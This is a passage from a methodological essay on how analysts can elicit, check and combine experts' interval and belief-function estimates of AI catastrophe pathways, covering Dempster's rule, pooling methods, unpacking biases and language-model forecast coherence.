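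That makes C/(C+N) unstable when evidence is scarce. Swapping the 0.001 and the 0.003 raises it from 25% to 75%, and under total ignorance it is undefined (0/0). The same swap raises the equal split only from 49.9% to 50.1%, but the equal split depends on how finely the analyst has divided the frame. Under total ignorance, it gives catastrophe 1/2 if the frame is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 10/11 if the frame lists ten pathways and "no catastrophe".

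The choice of rule also affects how the estimate changes when an analyst trusts an expert less. In Lohn's example, the analyst considers an expert with the triplet [0.2, 0.8, 0] to be 30% reliable. Multiplying C and N by 0.3 and moving the rest to ignorance gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. C/(C+N) stays at 20%, but the equal split rises from 20% to 41%, so doubting the expert about doubles the estimated risk. For the skeptics and the concerned group in the table, the equal split gives 25% and 50%, which reduces a 250-fold disagreement to a twofold one. It seems better to report C and 1 − N, and to ask the expert directly for a probability if somebody needs one.

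A published probability can't be converted into an interval without more information, because a triplet has two free values and a probability fixes only one relation between them. Under Lohn's formula, a probability of 0.25 fits both [0.25, 0.75, 0], which has a plausibility of 0.25, and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which has a plausibility of 0.997. The expert may also have used "probability" to mean strength of evidence, in which case her triplet could be [0.25, 0, 0.75], which has a plausibility of 1.

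One more question can settle the interval. Lohn suggests asking the expert how plausible the outcome is, or what fraction of the information needed for the assessment she has. Suppose she says she has 40% of the information. Ignorance is then 0.6, C is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, N is 0.3, and the interval runs from 10% to 70%. This result also depends on reading her 25% estimate as C/(C+N). Under the equal split, the estimate would be C plus half the ignorance, so C would have to be 0.25 − 0.3, which is negative, and no triplet would match both answers. Asking for C and N directly avoids the problem.

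### Checking the list and bounding a union

Separate experts can each give a sensible interval and still contradict one another. For a full list of disjoint outcomes, the first check is

sum of lower values ≤ 1 ≤ sum of upper values.

*Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2022) proves that the lower values cannot sum to more than 1 and the upper values cannot sum to less than 1. Any distribution that respects the intervals gives each outcome a probability between its lower and upper value, and these probabilities sum to 1.

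A list can pass this check and still contain a bound that no distribution consistent with the list can reach. If "no catastrophe" has a lower value of 90%, an upper value of 15% for "attack first" is too high, because at most 10% is left. A second check therefore requires that each outcome's upper value plus the lower values of all the other outcomes is at most 1, and that its lower value plus the upper values of all the other outcomes is at least 1.

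Miranda describes a game-show contestant who fails both checks. He first pays 10,500 euros for two prizes that depend on the same draw from an urn and together never pay more than 10,000. He then revises his prices, paying 5,000 for the first prize and saying he would sell the second only for more than 6,000. He is no longer certain to lose money. But if the first prize is worth at least 5,000 to him and the two together never pay more than 10,000, he should be willing to sell the second for anything above 5,000.

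When the lower values sum to more than 1, at least one expert is wrong, but the analyst cannot tell which from the arithmetic alone. A bound that no distribution in the set reaches is only loose, and the analyst can replace it with the most extreme value that some distribution in the set reaches, as *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) describes.

A list that passes both checks gives bounds for any union of outcomes. For a set of outcomes E,

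lower(E) = max(sum of lower values in E, 1 − sum of upper values outside E),

upper(E) = min(sum of upper values in E, 1 − sum of lower values outside E).

The first formula appears in *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019), and the second follows by applying it to "not E". Together, the outcomes in E must receive at least the sum of their lower values. They must also receive at least the probability left over when every outcome outside E has its upper value. The lower bound is the larger of these two amounts.

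Here is an invented list that passes both checks:

| Outcome | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Attack first | 1% | 6% |
| Loss of control first | 1% | 5% |
| Other pathway first | 0% | 1% |
| No catastrophe | 90% | 95% |

The lower values in E for a catastrophe by any pathway sum to 2%, but "no catastrophe" has a probability of at most 95%, so the lower bound is 5%. The upper values sum to 12%, but "no catastrophe" has a probability of at least 90%, so the upper bound is 10%. For the two named pathways alone, the lower bound is max(2%, 1 − 96%) = 4% and the upper bound is again 10%.

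The improvement from 2–12% to 5–10% comes entirely from the interval for "no catastrophe". If no expert had assessed that outcome, the analyst could only have added up the pathway figures. It therefore pays to ask someone about the evidence for and against "no catastrophe" as a question of its own. (The 1% cap on "other" is brave. With a looser cap, the bounds for a catastrophe of any kind would stay at 5–10%, but the lower bound for the named pathways would fall back towards 2%.)

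If the list has to yield single probabilities, we must also choose how to convert it. Cuzzolin (2022), in *The intersection probability*, observes that interval lists lack the natural conversion that belief functions have, and he proposes going the same fraction of the way up every interval. The lower values in the table fall 8 points short of 100%, and the widths add up to 15 points, so the fraction is 8/15. This gives 92.7% for "no catastrophe" and a total of 7.3% for catastrophe.

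The union formula can also miss evidence shared between pathways. Suppose 5% of the evidence points to "attack or loss of control first" without favouring either, 50% supports "no catastrophe" and the remaining 45% lies on the pair "other or no catastrophe". Written as intervals, attack and loss of control are each 0–5%, "other" is 0–45% and "no catastrophe" is 50–95%. From these intervals, the formula gives "attack or loss of control first" a lower bound of 0, although belief in it is 5%. The intervals don't record the shared evidence that made the beliefs superadditive. Different assignments of masses can match the same intervals, according to *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025). An expert with shared evidence should therefore state it as a mass on the pair.

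### When people judge the parts to exceed the whole

The checks assume that an analyst's wording of an outcome doesn't affect experts' estimates, but psychologists have good evidence that it does. According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Describing an event in more detail makes it seem more probable, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. *Time Unpacking Effect on Intertemporal Decision-Making* gives the standard example, in which people judge death from an unnatural cause to be more likely when the description mentions car accidents, homicide, suicide and fires.

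Unpacking "AI catastrophe" into a list of pathways may in itself raise the total. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes a similar task, in which participants read three medical cases and judged the probability of every possible diagnosis. Some saw a short list with two named diagnoses and "other", and others saw a long list that split "other" into specific diseases. The probabilities should have summed to 100%, but they summed to more in all three cases, with both lists and whether people answered in words or numbers. The excess was significantly larger with the long list.

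The excess also grows with the number of parts. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains this by supposing that people judge a probability from a small mental sample of cases and then shade the result towards one half, as someone with little data might. If the sample has N cases and the shading has strength α, the judged probabilities of M disjoint parts exceed the judged probability of the whole by

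(M − 1) × α/(N + 2α).

With α = 1 and N = 98, each additional part adds one percentage point to the summed estimate. Suppose ten pathways each have a true probability of 0.1%, for a true total of 1%. The model predicts a judgement of about 2% for the whole and about 1.1% for each pathway, so the analyst's sum is about 11%. An error of one percentage point would hardly matter for a coin toss, but it is about ten times the true probability of each pathway here. The figures are invented, and N here is unrelated to Lohn's N, but the example shows why long lists of unlikely pathways deserve suspicion.

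People do not always overshoot. Support theory predicts that the probabilities of an event and its opposite will sum to about one, and *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* reports no average excess when exactly two parts cover every case. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* cites earlier experiments in which such pairs averaged 0.916. (Confusingly, it calls a sum below one "subadditivity", the word most psychologists use for a sum above one.)

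Upper probabilities are also subadditive, but this isn't an error, because each upper value is correct by itself. People in the unpacking experiments gave single probabilities, which have to be additive, so at least one of their numbers was wrong.

Lower values let an analyst distinguish imprecision from unpacking. Suppose an expert gives lower values of 3% for "attack first", 3% for "loss of control first", and 4% for "one or the other first". Lower probabilities are superadditive, so the last figure should be at least 6%. Unpacking can produce this shortfall, but imprecision cannot. Checking for it requires asking each expert one extra question, about the whole, preferably before they see the list of parts.

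### Tests on language models

Forecasting systems built on language models now compete with expert human forecasters, so analysts may well ask them for pathway estimates too. These estimates often fail the same checks as human estimates, but the errors don't always go in the same direction.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave two systems 160 texts to classify and asked separately for the probability of each of three mutually exclusive labels. The three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They summed to 0.71 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, when the researchers read them from the probabilities of its first output word. Neither system showed the unpacking effect, which support theory predicts will lead people to give "the label is B or C" a higher probability than "the label is not A".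 Both systems did the reverse. An analyst therefore can't correct a model's pathway estimates by assuming that it shares this human bias.

Some models do better when there are only two complementary outcomes. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared GPT-5 with people who had judged state results in the 2020 US presidential election. GPT-5's probabilities for complementary outcomes summed almost exactly to one, while people's reliably did not. But this is an easier test than a list of pathways.

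Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence as the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by trading at a model's stated probabilities. They asked 15 models about stock returns. In one case, the probabilities for two adjacent ranges were 0.400 and 0.383, but the probability for the combined range was 0.817, more than their sum of 0.783. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least coherent. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

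The quick fix for a list that fails is to move its numbers to the nearest consistent set. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a slower method, which trains a second model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together. The original forecasts came from GPT-5.1 with web search. For sets of outcomes of which exactly one had to occur, the squared gap between the forecasts' total and 1 averaged 0.224, equivalent to a typical miss of almost 0.5. The quick fix removed every inconsistency and improved the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, by 2.8%. The second model improved the score by 9.3% and cut the squared gap by 90%, but without the reasoning it improved the score by only 2.7%.

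These tests asked language models ordinary questions, and GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models. Still, the result suggests that when pathway estimates sum to the wrong total, the analyst should send them back to the experts with everyone's reasons, and rescale only as a last resort.

### Accuracy and scoring

There is little evidence on whether asking for an interval makes experts less accurate. Many who use such intervals argue that setting bounds improves thinking about the best estimate, but Hanea and colleagues say this needs more research. Lohn thinks it could either help or hurt accuracy. Probabilities have the advantage that analysts have had more practice with them, but judging how reliable a source is may be easier than judging whether its claim is true, as with a witness in court.

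Scoring intervals is harder than scoring probabilities. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. A forecaster whose belief is the range from 60% to 80% has no single expected score to maximise, because each probability in the range gives a different one. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, recover earlier results showing that no deterministic score is strictly proper for such forecasts if the forecaster knows nothing about how the decision-maker will use them.

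If the forecaster knows exactly how the decision-maker will use her interval, she may have no reason to reveal her ignorance. When the decision-maker takes the midpoint, for example, 0–10% earns the same score as a flat 5%. Singh and colleagues propose that the decision-maker announce only the chances of using various rules, such as averaging or assuming the worst, and then score the forecast with a rule drawn at random. They prove that a score built this way can be strictly proper. The result is mathematical, and applying it would require a minister or insurer to say in advance how they might treat an interval.

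Any scoring method needs outcomes, and waiting for AI catastrophes to provide them is unacceptable. An analyst can instead test experts on smaller events that resolve soon, such as AI-enabled intrusions over the next year. If an expert means her intervals as bounds on probabilities, they imply that the expected number of events lies between the sum of her lower values and the sum of her upper values, whatever the dependence between the events. For 100 events at 2–6% each, that range is 2 to 6. Fifteen occurrences would count heavily against her if the events were roughly independent, but much less if a single new attack tool had caused most of them. Intervals of 0–100% would pass any such test, so the analyst also has to check how wide the intervals are. Hanea and colleagues warn that measuring performance reliably takes many more test questions for event probabilities than for quantities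 such as prices, which is why studies often leave those questions out.

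## Combining several experts on one pathway

An analyst with triplets from several experts must merge the opinions of experts who answered the same question and combine the different pathways into a total. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine belief functions, only merges the experts' opinions.

Using Dempster's rule to calculate the total can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an attack catastrophe at 15% and another puts the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe at 20%. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be below 20%, and if the pathways are independent it is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. An analyst who treated the two figures as competing estimates of the same event and applied Dempster's rule could get 4.2%.

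### Dempster's rule step by step

Lohn uses the same two numbers for two experts assessing a single catastrophe. Expert A is 15% confident that it will happen, and expert B is 20% confident.

Dempster's rule pairs every mass from A with every mass from B and multiplies them. Each product goes to whatever outcomes the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule throws the conflict away and divides everything else by one minus the conflict, so that the masses sum to one again. In symbols, with K for the conflict,

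m(S) = (sum of m_A(X) × m_B(Y) over all X and Y whose overlap is exactly S) / (1 − K).

The answer depends on what the experts mean by the other 85% and 80%. They may mean ignorance, which gives the triplets [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Or they may be certain of no catastrophe to that degree, which gives [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The four products are the same in both cases, but they go to different places:

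| A's mass | B's mass | Product | If the remainder is ignorance | If the remainder is certainty of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | Catastrophe, 0.20 | 0.03 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | Remainder, 0.80 | 0.12 | Catastrophe | Conflict |
| Remainder, 0.85 | Catastrophe, 0.20 | 0.17 | Catastrophe | Conflict |
| Remainder, 0.85 | Remainder, 0.80 | 0.68 | Ignorance | No catastrophe |

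If the remainder is ignorance, there is no conflict. Belief in a catastrophe is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32, and its plausibility is 1, because neither expert has offered any evidence against it. (This 0.32 has the same arithmetic as the 32% for independent pathways, since "at least one expert is reliable" and "at least one pathway leads to catastrophe" are both one minus a product. The meanings have nothing to do with each other.)

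If each expert assigns the rest of their mass to no catastrophe, the conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dividing by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 gives 0.03/0.71 = 0.042 for catastrophe and 0.958 for no catastrophe. The belief and plausibility of catastrophe are both 0.042 because neither expert left any mass unassigned.

So the same two experts' judgments can give a catastrophe a degree of support of 0.32 or 0.042, depending on how the analyst fills in information the experts did not provide.

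Yager's rule differs only in moving the conflict to ignorance instead of rescaling. In the case with conflict, the result is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.32. Lohn suggests this may be the better choice if the experts conflict because each has only part of the relevant information.

But K is a poor measure of disagreement. Two experts who both give [0.15, 0.85, 0] agree completely, yet their K is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255. Yager's rule would combine their opinions into one that is about 26% ignorance, even though neither expert expressed any. Merging the opinions of ten such experts all at once would give about 80% ignorance.

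The choice between the two rules matters less when the experts are vague. Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks A and B are each only 30% reliable, which changes their triplets to [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The conflict is then under 3%. Dempster's rule gives [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] and Yager's gives [0.076, 0.408, 0.516]. Under both rules, the combined belief is higher than either expert's own, because each expert leaves 0.7 uncommitted and the other's support mostly adds to their own.

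### Logarithmic and linear pooling

These rules add up evidence from separate sources. If two experts have read the same articles and drawn different conclusions, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which produces a compromise. The analyst raises each expert's mass to a power (one half each, for two experts with equal weight), multiplies the results, and rescales. For the 30% reliable experts, the mass on catastrophe is √(0.045 × 0.06) = 0.052, and the full triplet is [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between the two opinions.

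Linear pooling, the plain average, gives [0.0525, 0.2475, 0.7] here, which is practically the same. Linear and logarithmic pooling differ much more when the experts are far apart. For the skeptics' 0.001 and the concerned group's 0.25, linear pooling gives 12.6%, logarithmic pooling gives 1.8%, and Dempster's rule, if neither group admits ignorance, gives 0.03%. The higher figure largely determines the average, while the lower one pulls the logarithmic pool down.

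Logarithmic pooling of triplets can also turn two low estimates of catastrophe into certainty. Suppose A gives [0.15, 0, 0.85] and B gives [0.2, 0.8, 0]. A has no mass on "no catastrophe" and B has none on ignorance, so both products are zero. Catastrophe is the only nonzero entry left, and rescaling raises it to 1. A plain average gives [0.175, 0.4, 0.425]. An analyst should therefore check for zeros before pooling logarithmically.

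Lohn credits logarithmic pooling with giving the same answer whatever order the experts come in, but this needs care with the weights. If you pool A and B equally and then pool the result equally with C, C counts for as much as A and B together. It is simpler to pool everyone at once. (The property he names, external Bayesianity, concerns new evidence that reaches every expert. The analyst gets the same answer whether the experts update before she pools them or she pools first and updates the result.)

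### Where the 4.2% comes from

Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's estimate, because it matches Bayes' theorem starting from even odds when neither expert admits ignorance. An expert who starts at 50% and ends at 15% or 20% must have seen evidence against a catastrophe. If the two experts saw different evidence, combining it makes the odds against a catastrophe (85/15) × (80/20), or about 22.7 to 1, which is a 4.2% probability of catastrophe.

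But hardly anyone starts at 50% for an AI catastrophe. Suppose both experts started at 10%, perhaps because they had read the same survey, and then saw independent evidence. Now 15% and 20% are both increases, so each expert has seen evidence *for* a catastrophe, and together they should end up higher than either. Each figure already contains the shared prior, so the analyst has to divide it out once:

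combined odds = (odds from A × odds from B) / prior odds.

That gives (15/85) × (20/80) / (10/90) = 0.397, or a probability of about 28%. The answer is very sensitive to the prior:

| Shared prior | Combined probability from 15% and 20% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 17.5% | 17% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 1% | 81% |

The last row is correct if both experts started at 1% and their evidence doesn't overlap, but two experts who have each moved that far on AI risk were very likely persuaded by some of the same arguments. The analyst should ask each expert what probability she would have given before seeing her evidence. Otherwise the analyst doesn't know whether a second estimate of 15% should raise or lower the first.

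Kerkvliet and Meester (2015) raise a related objection in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*. Suppose past flips of a coin show that it lands heads 60% of the time, and an examination of its shape also gives 60%. Dempster's rule combines the two into 0.36/0.52 = 69%, although both sources agree on 60%. Kerkvliet and Meester argue that using the rule this way confuses independent evidence with independent phenomena. The 69% is the chance that two separate coins both landed heads, given that they landed the same way. They reject Dempster's rule but still use belief functions.

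It may be enough not to apply the rule to figures like these. The 60% is an estimate of a chance, and a second estimate of 60% gives no reason to change it. Some pathway figures are also estimates of a chance. If an expert multiplies the number of capable attackers by their chance of success and gets 15%, and a colleague does the same with other data and gets 20%, the sensible combined figure is between the two.

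### Two near-certain experts who disagree

Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in a 1984 book review, and returned to the rule in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, while the other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. They overlap only on the tumour, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales the remainder to 1, which makes the tumour certain.

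The result is worse when the example is about AI. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that an attack catastrophe will come first, another is 99% sure that loss of control will, and each leaves 1% for no catastrophe. Dempster's rule combines their estimates into certainty that there will be no catastrophe, even though both experts are 99% sure there will be one.

Defenders blame the inputs. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a belief function package for the statistical language R, cites a 2005 reply by R. Haenni, who attributed the surprising result to how the example models the situation. Each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If both are right about what they rule out, only the tumour remains. The guide repairs the model by giving each doctor a separate list of two diseases and joining the lists with "or". Belief in "meningitis or concussion" is then 0.98, and the plausibility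 of a tumour is 0.02.

A little doubt about the experts also removes the problem. If the analyst treats each alarmed AI expert as 99% reliable and assigns the remaining 1% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives about 49% to "attack first", 49% to "loss of control first" and 1.5% to "no catastrophe".

The defence is mostly convincing. Bayes' theorem with equal priors would reach the same absurd certainty from the same inputs, so the example is no reason to prefer ordinary probability. Still, people write zeros when they mean "very unlikely", and a rule that lets one careless zero rule out a possibility needs checking. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* goes further, arguing that the rule can let one source dictate the result and cannot manage conflict at all. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu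 and colleagues, 2026) proposed a new repair for the rule as recently as August 2026.

### Pearl's objections

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), the computer scientist Judea Pearl made a deeper criticism, which doesn't depend on extreme numbers. He argued that belief in an event is the probability that the evidence *proves* the event, while people who make decisions usually want the probability that it is true. An engineer with a broken circuit wants to know whether a component is faulty. If she acts instead on whether it can be proved faulty, she could replace the wrong parts.

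In his sandwich example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a fair coin to decide his guess, so Paul has a 50% chance of winning. But while the filling is unknown, neither side of the coin proves that Paul wins, so belief in his winning is 0. If Paul learns the filling, belief rises to 1/2, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on belief would therefore pay to learn the filling, even though it doesn't affect Paul's chance of winning. Likewise, a ministry that tied its policy to belief in a catastrophe could commission a study that would raise the figure whatever it found. Dempster's rescaling doesn't cause this problem, so replacing the rule would not help.

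Pearl also shows that belief functions handle "if" statements badly. Take two rules, "if A then B" with certainty 0.9 and "if not A then B" with certainty 0.7. Intuitively, belief in B should be at least 0.7. The usual encoding assigns each rule's certainty to the set of cases where that rule holds, and combining the two with Dempster's rule gives only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The gap is much larger with the low numbers of risk analysis. If an expert's belief in an attack catastrophe is 0.3 if a model's weights leak and 0.2 if they don't, the combined belief is 0.06 rather than at least 0.2. Experts on AI risk routinely give conditional answers, so this problem matters at least as much as the sandwich.

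His last objection is that likelihood ratios do the same job more simply. Evidence that supports an event to degree p corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p), and independent likelihood ratios can be multiplied. In the case where the remainder is ignorance, A's 0.15 becomes 1.18 and B's 0.20 becomes 1.25. Their product is 1.47, which equals 1/(1 − 0.32). Applying that ratio to a prior of 10% gives a probability of 14%. The combined belief of 0.32 is therefore not a lower bound on the probability once the analyst adds a prior that leans against the event.

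Pearl does grant that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", one that fits how people summarise what they have observed. When someone says "I think B is true but I am only 20% sure", she expects her listener to believe B more than before, and a mass of 0.2 on B captures that directly. He also accepts that discarding conflict makes sense in some cases, such as decoding two messages from a source that never contradicts itself. He sees the natural role of belief functions as a first stage, where people state their evidence before someone converts it into likelihoods.

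In defending belief functions against Pearl, Smets accepts that the literature contains many errors and blames people who apply Dempster's rules uncritically. Another published reply, *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, grants that Pearl's argument is correct under its assumptions, but questions whether the numbers always need a meaning independent of the process that uses them. Neither answer shows that belief can guide action directly. For pathway estimates, Pearl's own compromise seems the most useful. The analyst can collect triplets, merge the evidence, and then bring in a prior before anyone has to decide.

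### When the experts have read the same things

All of this assumes that the experts' evidence is independent, but on AI risk it rarely is. Specialists read the same papers, attend the same workshops and worry about the same thought experiments. Dempster's rule requires "distinct" evidence, and even Smets, who defends the rule, calls that concept ill-defined.

He describes how double counting arises. One analyst hears witnesses 1 and 2, another hears witnesses 2 and 3, and you hear only the two analysts. Suppose each witness's testimony supports a catastrophe to degree 0.1. Each analyst then has a belief of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and combining the two by Dempster's rule gives 0.34. This is higher than the correct value for three witnesses, 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, because it counts witness 2 twice. The error grows with the size of the panel. If ten experts have all read one article that supports a catastrophe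 to degree 0.1, and have no other evidence, Dempster's rule gives 0.65 rather than 0.1.

Discounting every expert helps only partly. Halving each of the ten experts' support to 0.05 still leaves a combined belief of 0.40. To get back to 0.1, the analyst would have to treat each expert as about 10% reliable. That figure depends on how many experts there are and how much evidence they share, not on how reliable any of them is.

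Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* gives a cautious rule for experts whose evidence overlaps. The analyst pairs off the experts' masses to minimize conflict, instead of multiplying them. If several pairings tie, she chooses the one that gives the least specific result. For [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], she can pair 0.15 on catastrophe and 0.80 on no catastrophe, which leaves 0.05 in conflict, compared with 0.29 under Dempster's rule. Rescaling puts 0.15/0.95 = 0.158 on catastrophe. Combining identical opinions leaves them unchanged, so the ten readers of one article keep their 0.1. The order of combination can change the result, so the analyst should combine all the experts at once.

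That minimum conflict is also a better warning sign than K. Cattaneo proves that the minimum equals the largest amount by which one expert's belief in an event exceeds the other's plausibility for the same event. It is zero for experts who agree, 0.05 for A and B, and 0.99 for the two doctors. But the rule doesn't change the doctors' result. A tumour is the only diagnosis they both consider possible, so the combined belief in a tumour is still 1.

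Averaging avoids both problems. It leaves the ten readers at 0.1, and it gives the doctors' patient 49.5% for meningitis, 49.5% for concussion and 1% for a tumour. But it never lets evidence accumulate. If ten experts had ten unrelated reasons to expect a catastrophe, each supporting it to 0.1, the average would still be 0.1, although their combined support should be 0.65.

Here is what each rule makes of A and B. Where there are two numbers, they are belief and plausibility:

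| Rule | Remainder is ignorance | Remainder is certainty of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.32 to 1 | 0.042 |
| Yager | 0.32 to 1 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Cattaneo | 0.20 to 1 | 0.158 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.174 to 1 | 0.174 |
| Linear pooling | 0.175 to 1 | 0.175 |

In other fields, analysts can weight sources by their past performance. Li and colleagues did this on 16 datasets from biology, medicine and other areas, using decision trees (simple classification programs) in place of experts. Their method had a better average rank than eight other belief function methods and three standard machine learning methods, and the performance weights contributed more than any of its other components. But the method learns those weights from cases where the right answer is known, and nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

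### Choosing a rule

The choice depends on what the experts know and how far apart their estimates are, both of which the analyst can find out before calculating anything. She can ask each expert to list the three or four pieces of evidence that most influenced the estimate, then compare the lists. If the lists don't show how much evidence the experts share, she can run the calculation both ways. If the rest of each expert's belief is assigned to ignorance, A and B's combined support for a catastrophe is 0.20 if B's evidence includes all of A's, and 0.32 if they share no evidence.

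| Situation | What to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence, little conflict | Use Dempster's rule on the evidence alone, and add any prior once, at the end | Hidden overlap inflates the result, and a prior left inside the figures can push it either way |
| Shared evidence, or several estimates of one chance | Average, or use Cattaneo's rule | Evidence that only one expert has gets too little weight |
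| Strong conflict | Report the camps separately and ask what divides them; if someone needs one figure, average, or discount each expert and then use Dempster's rule | A single figure hides the split, and a stray zero can decide the answer |

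## Keeping evidence that does not say which pathway will fail

After the analyst combines the experts' estimates for each pathway, she has one triplet per pathway, but some of her evidence may not fit any of them. Suppose an audit finds that a developer's training often fails to remove dangerous behaviour and that its staff rarely notice. A model that kept such behaviour could help an attacker or escape its developer's control, and the audit does not show which would happen first.

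Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar problem for AI as a whole. They call it the capability-control gap, the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap is relevant to misuse, loss of control and careless deployment. They argue that analysts must examine shared vulnerabilities before making claims about overall risk.

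A belief function can record such evidence as mass on a set of pathways. That mass counts towards "some catastrophe" but not towards any single pathway, so adding up the pathway figures leaves it out.

### One example in full

Experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe, people weaponising very powerful AI and people losing control of it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Let A be "loss of control first", B "AI-enabled attack first" and "none" no catastrophe within the period. The masses are invented:

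| Set | Mass | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.01 | Loss of control comes first |
| {B} | 0.02 | An attack comes first |
| {A, B} | 0.05 | One of the two happens, but not which comes first |
| {none} | 0.52 | No catastrophe |
| {A, B, none} | 0.40 | Nothing either way |

Pichon interprets the mass on a set as the probability of knowing only that the outcome is in that set. So there is a 5% probability that the evidence establishes only that a catastrophe will happen.

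Belief adds the masses that lie wholly inside an event:

Bel(A) = 0.01

Bel(B) = 0.02

Bel(A or B) = 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.08

Plausibility adds the masses that overlap it:

Pl(A) = 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.46

Pl(B) = 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.47

Pl(A or B) = 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.48

The separate lower values sum to 0.03 and the upper values to 0.93, but the interval for the total is [0.08, 0.48]. The lower sum omits the shared 0.05. The upper sum counts both the 0.05 and the 0.40 twice, which makes it 0.45 too high.

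As with the die, no single distribution gives both pathways their lowest probabilities, because the 0.05 has to go to one or the other.

### What separate teams lose

If each pathway has its own team, the loss-of-control team distinguishes only A from "not A". It has 0.01 for A and 0.02 + 0.52 = 0.54 against it, so its triplet is [0.01, 0.54, 0.45]. The attack team's triplet is [0.02, 0.53, 0.45]. The 0.05 for "A or B" becomes part of each team's ignorance. A team that asks only about A has no reason to separate "A or B" from "A, B or none", because both leave open whether A will happen.

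The teams can't recover the 0.05 by comparing their triplets, because very different evidence would give them the same ones. In every row of this table, A has a mass of 0.01, B has 0.02, and the two teams report exactly the triplets above:

| Evidence | {A, B} | {A, none} | {B, none} | {none} | Whole frame | Interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.48 |
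| No shared evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
| All the ignorance is about which pathway | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.48 exactly |
| Each pathway has its own open question | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.03 to 0.93 |

The lower value for the total could be anything from 0.03 to 0.48. The two triplets alone do not determine which value is correct.

Asking the teams for single probabilities doesn't help. If they split ignorance equally, the loss-of-control team would report 0.01 + 0.225 = 0.235 and the attack team 0.245, which add up to 0.48. Someone who applied the same rule to "catastrophe or none" would report 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28. The teams' total is higher because each team assigns half of the same ignorance to its own pathway.

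Careful teams may try to include the general evidence. If each assigns all 0.05 to its own pathway, the lower values become 0.06 and 0.07, and their sum of 0.13 overstates the 0.08 that the evidence supports. If each assigns half, the sum is right, but both teams report evidence for their own pathway that they don't have. The analyst needs to ask the teams how they used the general evidence before deciding whether a sum is too low or too high.

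This also affects Dung's proposal for a lower bound, which adds up the probabilities of separate stories of destruction after making each conditional on the earlier ones not happening. That is correct for ordinary probabilities, but if the figures are lower probabilities, the sum omits any evidence that doesn't favour a particular story.

### Asking about "no catastrophe"

Asking one more question, about "none", is enough to recover the lower bound. Belief in "none" is 0.52 and its plausibility is 0.52 + 0.40 = 0.92. The total is the opposite of "none", so its lower value is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08 and its upper value is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. The formula for bounding a union of outcomes gives the same result once "none" has its own interval.

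The analyst can also work out the shared mass. With two pathways, it is

m({A, B}) = Bel(A or B) − Bel(A) − Bel(B) = 0.08 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.05.

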